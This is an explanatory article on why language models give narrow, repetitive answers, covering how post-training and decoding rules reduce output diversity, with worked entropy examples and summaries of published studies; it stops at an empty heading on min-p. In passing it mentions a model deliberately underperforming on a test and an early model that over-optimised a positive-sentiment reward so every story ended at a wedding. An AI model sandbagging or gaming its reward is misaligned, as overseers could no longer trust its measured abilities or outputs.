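# How decoding and training narrow a language model's answers

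## How a model produces a response and what a loss of variety means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A user types a prompt, and the model generates a response. This process is partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Yet the responses are often nearly alike, even for questions with many good answers. A chat model asked a hundred times for a random number between 1 and 30 may answer 17 almost every time. Researchers call this mode collapse or diversity collapse (the mode of a distribution is its most probable value). A plainer word is narrowing, which means that one model's repeated responses to one prompt become less different from each other.

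Whether narrowing is a fault depends on the question. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that variation in responses is neither good nor bad until someone specifies the task. France has one capital, so a model that sometimes names another city is sometimes wrong. Some uncertain questions call for a single answer too. If the evidence makes a claim 80% likely, a good assistant would answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in eight runs out of ten and "no" in the other two. A request for a story idea, however, has thousands of acceptable answers. Narrowing is a loss when many answers are acceptable and the model has stopped giving most of them.

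### From probabilities to text

A model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It uses the text so far to compute a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing e^z for each token by the sum of e^z over all tokens. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

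The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit. It gives "1" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "7" a probability of 0.4 after "1", and the end marker a probability of 0.9 after "17". The probability that it answers 17 is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The last factor is needed because the model could add another digit after "17" and answer 170, for example. In longer responses, modest differences in token probability produce very large differences in the probability of the whole response. If every token in a twenty-token response has a probability of 0.99, the model produces that response word for word in about 82% of runs. If every token has a probability of 0.80, it does so in about 1% of runs.

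A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible responses to one prompt, and each wording of a prompt has its own distribution. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked models for random choices using 100 different lead-ins, some playful and some formal. In models that had completed only the first stage of training, the distribution changed considerably with the lead-in. For a random digit, one wording gave a clear peak at 7 and another favoured 1.

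Training and decoding can both narrow a model's responses. Training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers it uses to compute its scores, and so changes the output distribution. Decoding turns the resulting probabilities into text without changing the weights. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn, and truncation rules discard unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so even a model with a very even distribution gives the same response every time it gets the same prompt.

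Sampled responses alone don't show whether training or decoding narrowed them. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) avoided this problem by asking models for a random integer from 1 to 30 and computing the probability of every number directly from the model. The study compared 15 pairs of open models, each with a version from before post-training and one from after. Ansari measured the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. Post-training raised that share in every pair, by between 0.115 and 0.831. A common truncation rule, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, added a median of 0.035. So most of the narrowing was in the models' own distributions before truncation. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the comparison used a temperature of 1. A low temperature or greedy decoding can add far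 more narrowing.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues documents in whatever way fits the prompt, which makes it varied but awkward as an assistant. Developers then train this model further in several stages, together called post-training. Papers often call the finished model "instruction-tuned" or "aligned".

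In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses written by people or other models. Each training step raises the probability of the tokens in an example.

Preference training uses judgements of which of two or more responses is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company used it to train its InstructGPT models. People rank several outputs for the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. An algorithm called PPO then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. A later alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on ranked pairs of responses, without a reward model.

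Many recent models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or by running code against tests. Preference training and reinforcement learning usually penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, called the reference model. This penalty is optional, and the Olmo 3 models examined in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) had no such penalty in their reinforcement learning stage.

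OpenAI said that post-training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power and data used for pretraining. That is evidently enough to change some output distributions almost completely.

### Spread and centre

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log p, so rarer outcomes are more surprising. Entropy is the average surprise, H = −Σ p log p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

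If a question has two possible answers, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.693 nats, the highest that two answers allow. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. If A is certain, the entropy is zero. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is easier to picture. It is 2 for the even split and about 1.4 for the 90/10 split.

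Entropy measures how spread out a model's answers are, but not which answers are most likely. If training turns a 60/40 split in favour of A into a 90/10 split in favour of A, the most likely answer stays the same and the entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.325 nats. If training instead turns a 90/10 split in favour of A into a 90/10 split in favour of B, most users now get the opposite answer, but the entropy is unchanged. This second kind of change is a shift in the "centre" of the answers. For unordered answers, the centre is the most probable one; for quantities, it can also be the average.

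Real models show both changes, in various combinations. The entropies below are calculated from the figures Ansari reports for models asked to pick a random number from 1 to 30. An even distribution would have an entropy of 3.40 nats.

| Model | Favourite number, before → after post-training | Entropy in nats | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 17 → 17 | 3.34 → 3.19 | 28.3 → 24.4 |
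| Qwen3-8B | 17 → 17 | 2.73 → 0.21 | 15.4 → 1.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 → 15 | 2.82 → 0.05 | 16.8 → 1.05 |
| gemma-3-4b | 5 → 17 | 3.35 → 0.00 | 28.5 → 1.00 |

Qwen3-8B kept the same favourite number after further training, while the other numbers lost nearly all their probability. Qwen3-1.7B also lost its variety, but its favourite changed from 17 to 15. The probability of 17 fell from 0.178 in the base model to almost zero, and 15 ended with 0.993. The change of favourite in gemma-3-4b deserves less weight because its base version only slightly preferred 5 (a probability of 0.060, against 0.033 in an even distribution). Only three of the 15 pairs kept the same favourite. Some of these changes may come from the wording of the prompts, which differed somewhat between the two versions because a base model needs worked examples to answer at all.

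*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which the centre of a model's answers moved while their spread stayed the same. The experimenters asked the model to answer according to stated proportions and called it 200 times for each target. On every target that called for a mixture, the model gave the same answer in more than 94% of calls. When the experimenters swapped the proportions of two options, so that B should come up 70% of the time instead of A, the usual answer changed from A to B, but the model never produced the 70/30 mixture.

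Two distributions can have equal entropy and still differ. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) raised the temperature of aligned models until their entropy at least matched the base model's, but their random numbers were still further from a uniform distribution than the base model's.

### Unintended and deliberate narrowing

"Unintended" refers to the particular narrow result, since developers do choose to post-train a model. As far as anyone knows, no one at Google set out to make gemma-3-4b answer 17. In deliberate manipulation, someone intends the model to give a certain answer and plants it in the training data, writes it into a hidden instruction or optimises the model to give it. Deliberate manipulation also covers a model that strategically changes its own responses, for instance by underperforming on a test it could pass.

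After post-training, gemma-3-4b returns 17 with a probability of 0.9996. If the model had instead been fine-tuned on nothing but 17s, its responses would look the same, and so would their entropy. Entropy (H) is calculated only from the probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how they arose or which answer each belongs to.

The ambiguity is more serious for opinions than for numbers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models and measured the probability of each answer option. One model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, showed an approval rating of more than 99% for Joe Biden. The same model's answers on religion were conservative, which fits poorly with the idea that someone deliberately gave it a political line. Santurkar and colleagues also found that models trained on human feedback had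 shifted, compared with base models, toward the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The Biden result seems more likely to be a by-product of whose judgements went into the training, though the probabilities cannot establish this.

### The dispute over text-davinci-002

People have misidentified the cause of narrowing even when nobody suspected manipulation. The best-known case began with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post published by the AI safety company Conjecture on 8 November 2022. Its original title ended with "due to RLHF". The post was about text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI sold access to. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave almost the same response every time, saying that there is no one answer. When asked for a random integer up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the older model davinci gave a fairly even distribution with a slight lean toward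 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* acknowledged. It had been reasonable to suspect RLHF, because pretraining rewards a model for matching the variety of its data, while reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores highest, and one response can score highest every time. The confusion was also understandable because OpenAI had announced its InstructGPT models as products of RLHF, and added in a footnote that the versions on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method". That method was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, from Scale, the company that supplied OpenAI with human feedback,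 also reports that text-davinci-002 was trained with supervised fine-tuning, and that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released on 28 November 2022, was trained with RLHF using PPO.

Even after the correction, RLHF may still have contributed to the narrow responses. According to a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, few if any of them base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF and already gave narrow responses, supervised fine-tuning on their outputs could have passed that narrowness on to the new model.

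A direct test seemed possible once text-davinci-003 was available. A 2023 comparison gave the same random-number prompts to both models and to their base model, code-davinci-002, and measured the entropy over the possible numbers. Text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. On one prompt, the base model at first seemed to have the lowest entropy of the three, but the experimenters had used the wrong base model, davinci, and the result faded when they switched to code-davinci-002. Across four prompts, the models showed no consistent order of entropy. The experimenters concluded that they knew of no strong argument that RLHF causes more collapse than fine-tuning does.

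Four prompts are a small sample, and two of them imitated a programming session or a command line, which are very different from the conversations that post-training targets. Critics also objected to the measure. Users of text-davinci-003 complained that its poems nearly always rhymed and stayed relentlessly cheerful, whatever the request. The entropy at a single token can miss this, because a model may have many options at each word and still produce the same kind of text. For example, by one account, an early OpenAI model that had trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment ended every story at a wedding party. The Biden figure also comes from text-davinci-003, so on at least some questions that model's answers had almost no variety left.

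None of this could isolate the effect of RLHF, because the OpenAI models may have differed in their data as well as their training method, and outsiders could not inspect either. Another commenter under the correction proposed training several models by different methods on known data. Open models later made something close to that possible, because their developers publish the data and a saved copy of the model after each training stage. Samanta and colleagues followed two such families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, from base model to final version, and Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 that share one base model. Both groups found a large loss of variety at supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began.

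## Measuring variety from repeated answers

Entropy is simple to compute when a question has a short list of possible answers, such as the numbers from 1 to 30, but a request for a story has no such list. Two stories can differ in every sentence and still share a plot, so anyone measuring variety first has to decide which differences count. Some measures compare tokens, some compare whole strings of text, and some compare meanings. Token measures need the model's probabilities, which commercial providers don't always supply, while measures of meaning can work from sampled responses alone.

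### Tokens and whole responses

The most local measure is the entropy of the next token, H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the probability of token v at position t. It doesn't depend on whether the choice of token matters to a reader, so an even choice between "big" and "large" has the same entropy as an even choice between "survived" and "died".

The entropy of a whole response is the expected sum of these values over its tokens, H = E[H_1 + H_2 + … + H_N], where N is the length in tokens. Nobody can list every possible response to compute this exactly, but Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) explain in *LLM Probability Concentration* that the sum along one sampled response is an unbiased estimate, and that averaging over several responses makes it steadier. A drawback of this measure is that longer responses usually have higher entropy because they contain more choices, even if the model is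 equally predictable at each step.

Dividing the entropy H by the answer's length in tokens, N, and taking the exponential gives the branching factor, B = exp(H/N). A tree that splits into B branches at each of N steps has B^N endpoints, so B is the effective number of next tokens at an average step. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor was much lower in post-trained models than in base models.

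The branching factor still does not account for meaning, so it can be very misleading. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens and chooses evenly between two synonyms at each one. The branching factor is 2, and the roughly one million possible responses all have the same content. Now suppose a model writes 100 tokens, choosing evenly between two different plots at the first token, with every later token certain. The total entropy is 0.693 nats and the branching factor is 1.007, almost the value for a deterministic model, although users get two different stories.

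### Counting meanings

Semantic entropy deals with synonyms by grouping responses before counting them. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the experimenter samples n responses, compares them in pairs, and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other. With n_i responses in cluster i, the entropy is −Σ (n_i/n) log(n_i/n). The model's probabilities, if available, can replace the raw counts.

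The result depends on a judgment about which answers belong in the same cluster, such as whether "time is a river that carries us along" and "time is a river nobody steps in twice" are one idea or two. The formula also treats all clusters as equally different, so a set of similar ideas can score as high as a set of unrelated ones.

As an example, suppose a model writes 16 metaphors for time. Twelve compare time to a river, two to a thief, one to a weaver and one to a candle. The shares are 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, so the entropy is

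0.75 × 0.288 + 0.125 × 2.079 + 2 × 0.0625 × 2.773 = 0.822 nats.

The effective number of answers is exp(0.822) = 2.28. Four metaphors used equally often would give the maximum entropy, ln 4 = 1.386 nats, so the normalised entropy is 0.822 / 1.386 = 0.59.

Collision probability, C = Σ p², is an alternative that is easier to explain to a non-specialist. It is the chance that two independent responses match, and its reciprocal is another effective number. Here C = 0.5625 + 0.0156 + 2 × 0.0039 = 0.586, which corresponds to 1.71 equally common metaphors. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) base their account of narrowing on collision probability in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

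Why do the same 16 responses give 2.28 on one count and 1.71 on the other? Squaring a small share makes it tiny, so rare answers hardly affect C, while entropy gives them more weight. Splitting the two thief metaphors into separate ideas makes this visible:

| Cluster sizes | Entropy (nats) | exp(entropy) | Collision probability | 1 / collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 2, 1, 1 | 0.822 | 2.28 | 0.586 | 1.71 |
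| 12, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.909 | 2.48 | 0.578 | 1.73 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.386 | 4.00 | 0.250 | 4.00 |

The two effective numbers are the Hill numbers of order 1 and order 2, from a family of measures ecologists use for species diversity. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this family to items that partly resemble each other. The choice of order can change how sources rank. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), human sentence completions had the highest normalised entropy over words of any source but were only average on a collision measure. So a finding that people are "more diverse" than models may depend on whether the measure gives more weight to a long tail of rare answers or to the absence of a dominant one. Collision probability is insensitive to that tail, so C would barely change if a model lost most of its rare answers.

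### Why small samples look too narrow

The 0.822 nats in the example is probably too low, because chance tends to make the observed shares more uneven than the real ones, and an answer that never turns up adds nothing to the sum. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, so its true entropy is 0.693 nats. If an experimenter samples it twice, the responses match half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and differ half the time, which gives 0.693. The average estimate is 0.347, half the true value.

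Sample sizes in published work are often small enough for this to matter. McCabe and colleagues call ten responses per prompt typical. If the frequency of meanings follows Zipf's law (the second most common meaning appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on), they expect ten samples to miss at least one meaning when there are more than four. In their tests of five post-trained models on four sets of questions, the plain formula with ten samples underestimated entropy on average. They used an entropy computed from 100 samples and the models' own probabilities as the true value.

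One correction uses the number of answers that appear exactly once, because if there are many, the sample has probably missed others. The Good-Turing estimate of coverage is 1 − f/n, where f is the number of answers seen once and n is the sample size. In the metaphor example it is 1 − 2/16 = 0.875, which suggests that about an eighth of the model's probability lies on metaphors it hasn't produced. The Chao-Shen estimator multiplies each observed share by this coverage, then gives more weight to answers that a sample could easily have missed. For the 16 metaphors, this raises the entropy from 0.82 to 1.10 nats and the effective number from 2.28 to about 3.0. McCabe and colleagues proposed a refinement that had a lower error than the plain formula for every model and question set they tried. No correction is perfect, because an unbiased estimator of entropy does not exist in general (*SENECA*,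 2026).

Collision probability has the advantage that the share of matching pairs gives an estimate that is correct on average for any sample of two or more responses. Of the 120 distinct pairs among the 16 responses, 67 match, a share of 0.558. This is slightly below 0.586 because it leaves out the comparison of each response with itself.

Entropy estimated from a few samples tends to fall further below the true value for varied models, because they have more rare answers to miss. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version on ten samples each will therefore usually understate how much variety post-training removed.

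### Similarity without clusters

Drawing cluster boundaries is laborious, so many studies use embeddings instead. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and places texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. The mean embedding distance is the average of 1 − cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs of responses, where e_i and e_j are the embeddings of the two responses.

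This is closely related to collision probability. Skobelev and colleagues define a general version, C = E[k(Y, Y′)], where Y and Y′ are independent responses and k is any similarity score between 0 and 1. If k is 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise, C is the ordinary collision probability. If k is a cosine rescaled to run from 0 to 1, C is a mean similarity in which near matches count partially.

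However, the mean distance between answers doesn't show how they are distributed. A set with one dominant idea and a few outliers can have the same mean as a set of mild variations. The mean also rises little once a set is already varied. If ideas are completely unlike one another, going from 10 equally common ideas to 20 raises the mean distance only from 0.90 to 0.95.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles when the number of distinct ideas doubles. It puts the pairwise similarities of n responses in an n × n matrix K and finds the eigenvalues λ of K/n, which describe how the responses spread over independent directions. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities, and the Vendi score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). If the 16 metaphors have a similarity of 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, the eigenvalues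 are the cluster shares and the score is 2.28 again. If the similarity function instead gives different metaphors a similarity of 0.7, a realistic figure for answers to one prompt, the same responses score 1.59. The score also depends on sample size, and *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) distinguishes the value for a finite sample from the value for the whole distribution.

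In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated points, but on real sentences from Wikipedia its agreement with the true order fell to about half. The Vendi score did better on all three properties, and graph entropy did best overall. No measure responded to only one property, so a higher score could mean more ideas or just more distant ones. Results also changed with the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance, for example, detected evenness poorly with one model and well with another.

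In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) measure variety with a base model instead of embeddings. They give the model the responses one after another and record how surprising the last one is, per byte of text, given the earlier ones. If the responses repeat each other, the last is easy to predict. Random characters would also be hard to predict and would score as highly varied, so they multiply the surprise by a coherence term that is low when the base model assigns each response a low probability on its own. On sets of human-written responses built to be varied or repetitive, the best threshold on this score sorted 84.6% correctly, against 89.7% for a sentence-embedding measure. Even with the coherence term, scrambled responses scored higher (0.29) than coherent, varied ones (0.19) in a small synthetic test with one of their two scoring models.

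### Scores that miss a complete collapse

Some commonly used scores do not measure variety between responses. The clearest examples come from diffusion language models, which produce a whole text in steps by removing noise. Exact probabilities are hard to compute for these models, so developers often report two substitutes. One is token entropy, which despite its name has little to do with the next-token entropy described above. It is the entropy of the token frequencies within each finished text, averaged over texts. The other is generative perplexity, the exponential of the generated text's average surprise per token under a fixed outside model, such as GPT-2 Large. Lower values are supposed to be better.

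Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, took 3,000 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and replaced more and more of them with copies of a single passage. Token entropy stayed at 5.437 ± 0.001 nats, even when all 3,000 passages were identical. Generative perplexity appeared to improve, falling from 14.1 to 8.9.

Both scores average a number computed from each text separately, so they measure variety within texts, not between them. If a passage has a rich vocabulary, 3,000 copies of it have the same average token entropy as one copy. Conversely, a thousand texts that each repeat a different word have an average token entropy of zero, even though no two of them share a word.

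Perplexity has another problem. Before the adjustment for length, the average surprise under the outside model equals H(generator) + KL(generator ‖ outside model), where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. A generator can lower this sum by moving closer to the outside model or by becoming less varied.

A collapsed set can beat real text on both perplexity and token entropy if the repeated passage is well chosen. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 512 passages for one with low perplexity and high token entropy, then copied it 512 times. The copies had a perplexity of 6.43 and an entropy of 5.735 nats, against 15.14 and 5.443 for the real passages. Checking for exact duplicates would not catch all such failures. In another test, the same group changed only names and numbers in one article and got 512 distinct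 texts that shared 986 of their 1,024 tokens.

Both groups created the collapse by hand, so these tests don't show how often real models fail this way. Next-token entropy, where available, would also detect the extreme case, because a model that always writes the same text has a next-token entropy of zero at every step.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used embedding similarity in *Artificial Hivemind* to measure repetition on requests that people actually make. They filtered a collection of real chatbot conversations to about 26,000 open-ended queries and chose 100 of them. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model generated 50 responses to each query, at a temperature of 1.0 and with truncation at 90% of the probability. For every model and query, they computed the average cosine similarity between the 50 responses.

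The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired responses from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Min-p, a decoding method intended to increase variety, reduced the most extreme repetition, but 81% of response pairs still had similarities above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

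In one of the study's examples, 25 models gave 1,250 responses to a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the responses seemed to form two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), using new responses and some of the original ones. Their results did not support the division into two groups. In new data from 15 models, the flat map captured only 25–41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and three kinds of clustering algorithm all found more than two clusters. In a more direct test that did not use embeddings, they had a language model record what each response compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original responses,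 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, while many other images appeared less often still. Time was also a favourable example for showing sameness, because its responses were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

This corrects the description of the answers without making them look much more varied, since one dominant metaphor with a thin tail of others is arguably narrower than two real clusters would be. Among the new responses that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86 across all 15 models pooled together. The average entropy of the individual models can be no higher than that of the pool. The tail does matter for remedies, because it shows that the models can already produce other metaphors, and rewording the prompt raised measured diversity.

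The objection to the baseline, which uses random pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, is more serious. Such responses share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any sensible answers to one prompt will look similar by comparison. In one version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter comparison from pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Depending on how they identified different ideas, these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for unrelated prompts, and 20% or 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

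A mean similarity of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret. If two answers with different ideas score 0.7 and two with the same idea score 1, a mean of 0.8 implies that a third of pairs share an idea, as they would with three equally common ideas. If two answers with the same idea score 0.9 because their wording differs, the same mean implies that half the pairs share an idea.

Even against the stricter baseline, the original study's 61.2% of pairs above 0.8 is roughly two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs. This baseline may be too strict, because both responses in each pair came from language models. If models share a style when they write on a given topic, that style raises the baseline and hides part of the effect. The new models also showed no sign that the problem had gone away, with an average within-model similarity of 0.805. Real repetition remains the best explanation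 for at least part of the result, but the original figures overstate it.

### What a fair baseline looks like

A fair comparison changes only the thing under test and keeps the prompt, response length, number of samples and measure the same. A test of what post-training did to a model compares it with the same model before post-training, using the same decoding settings. A test of whether a model's answers are too narrow for a task compares them with the answers the task calls for. This is easy for random numbers, since the target is an even distribution, but for metaphors it means collecting answers from people.

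Skobelev and colleagues express such a comparison as a ratio, R = C(model) / C(target). A ratio of 1 means that the model repeats itself as often as the target does, and a ratio of 2 means that it has half as many effective answers. They compared four small post-trained models with real responses to three large opinion surveys, and three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. They also compared the structure of the models' code with that of human solutions to programming problems. Those ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the programmers.

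Nobody has yet compared models with people on the open-ended Hivemind queries. People also repeat each other, and "time is a river" is a very old metaphor, so the models' preference for it could reflect how people write. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants on three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them. Researchers would also have to decide whether a human baseline should measure variety across people or within one person. A hundred people who each write one metaphor will probably produce more variety than one person who writes a hundred, and a model sampled a hundred times could reasonably be compared with either.

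## How decoding removes alternatives

Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and five tokens could come next: "river" (0.50), "thief" (0.25), "weaver" (0.15), "candle" (0.07) and "mirror" (0.03). The entropy is 1.269 nats, so the effective number of options is exp(1.269) = 3.56. If the software samples directly from these probabilities, any of the five can appear. Most decoding rules make some of them rarer or impossible.

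### The common rules

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability, argmax p(v), so it always writes "river". Developers often use it to approximate the most probable response, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) points out, but it can miss that response. If "river" leads to ten equally likely endings and "thief" to only one, each river response has a probability of 0.05, while the thief response, which greedy decoding never produces, has a probability of 0.25.

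Temperature divides every score by a number T before the softmax:

p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ exp(z_u / T)

This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities, which favours the large ones and lowers the effective number to 2.21. Setting T = 2 takes their square roots and raises the number to 4.50. Temperature never removes a token, but at T = 0.5 "mirror" comes up about once in 380 draws instead of once in 33. The formula is undefined at T = 0. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), software that offers T = 0 usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding.

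The remaining rules truncate, which means that they delete some tokens and divide the probabilities of the others by their sum, Z.

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, only "river" and "thief" remain. The rule ignores how good the deleted tokens were, so it would also delete eight of ten equally likely options.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.85, the running total is 0.50, 0.75 and then 0.90, so it keeps three.
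- Min-p keeps every token with p(v) ≥ p_base × p_max, where p_max is the probability of the favourite. With p_base = 0.1 the threshold here is 0.05, and only "mirror" goes. If the favourite had a probability of 0.95, the threshold would be 0.095 and no other token could pass it.
- Locally typical sampling ranks tokens by |−log p(v) − H|, the gap between a token's surprise and the entropy of the whole distribution. It then keeps tokens from the top of that list until their probabilities add up to at least τ. It can therefore delete a token for being too predictable.

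| Rule | river | thief | weaver | candle | mirror | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 3.56 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.734 | 0.183 | 0.066 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 2.21 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.89 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Min-p, p_base = 0.1 | 0.515 | 0.258 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0 | 3.22 |
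| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the rule keeps only "thief" because its surprise of 1.386 nats is the closest to the entropy of 1.269 and its probability of 0.25 exceeds τ. At τ = 0.85, the rule would keep the same three tokens as top-p. In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested real models and found that locally typical sampling with τ = 0.2 deleted the most probable token at 8.8% of steps.

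### Small cuts over a long response

A cut that looks mild at one token can remove most of the possible responses. If a response consisted of 20 independent choices like the one above, top-p 0.85 would lower the effective number of options at each choice from 3.56 to 2.67, and the effective number of whole responses would fall by a factor of about 320. Because top-p keeps 90% of the probability at each step, 88% of the responses produced by unrestricted sampling (1 − 0.9^20) would contain at least one token that top-p removes. Removing only 1% of the probability at each step would still exclude 63% of such responses over 100 tokens.

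Real text is less regular, because at many steps one token is nearly certain and a cut removes almost nothing. Khanbayov and Kurban measured how quickly two similar rules produce different text. All the rules above except locally typical sampling keep the top of the same ranked list, so at any step the tokens kept by one rule include all those kept by the other. The total variation distance between the two distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in token probability) is then 1 − Z_A/Z_B, where Z_A and Z_B are the smaller and larger of the total probabilities the two rules keep. For top-p and min-p in the table, it is 1 − 0.90/0.97 = 0.072.

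Khanbayov and Kurban compared min-p at 0.05 with top-p at 0.95 on school mathematics problems, using a small Qwen3 model. They linked the random draws so that the two outputs would stay identical for as long as possible. The outputs had diverged in 73% of cases after 256 tokens and in 93.5% after 1,024, but the model solved nearly the same number of problems under either rule. In one case, the outputs diverged at the ninth token and both still reached the correct answer. Changing the decoding rule therefore nearly always changes the wording of a long response, but often doesn't change anything that matters to the user.

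### Renormalising at every step

Dividing by the sum Z also changes the relative odds of the surviving responses, because Z differs from step to step. Kempton and Burrell (2025) argue in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* that this distortion is a fundamental defect of decoding strategies.

Suppose a response can begin with A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. After A, two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, and a few others share the rest. After B, ten tokens have a probability of 0.10 each. The most likely response starts with A and has a probability of 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, while each response that starts with B has a probability of 0.05. Top-k with k = 2 keeps 0.95 of the probability after A but only 0.20 after B. Dividing by these sums raises the most likely response from 0.30 to 0.316 and each of the two remaining B responses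 from 0.05 to 0.25. Those two are now almost as likely as the most likely response, although all ten B responses were equally likely before top-k removed the other eight.

Top-p limits this effect because it always keeps at least a fraction p of the total probability. With p = 0.85, it can multiply a token's probability by at most 1.18, whereas top-k multiplied each B ending by 5. Kempton and Burrell find a large distortion for top-k and temperature and a smaller one for top-p. In the first version of their paper, they called the distortion the major cause of top-k's poor performance relative to top-p, but the published abstract no longer includes that claim.

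The alternative, called global normalisation, is to delete all responses that contain a forbidden token and rescale the rest by a single number. It would preserve the six-to-one odds in the example but give less variety, with an effective number of 3.1 responses against 3.9 for the stepwise version. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) reports the same pattern in real text, where globally normalised samples shared more word sequences with one another and a moderate amount of distortion may even have helped. Renormalising therefore changes which responses survive, but it doesn't seem to be a major cause of narrowing.

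### The dispute over min-p

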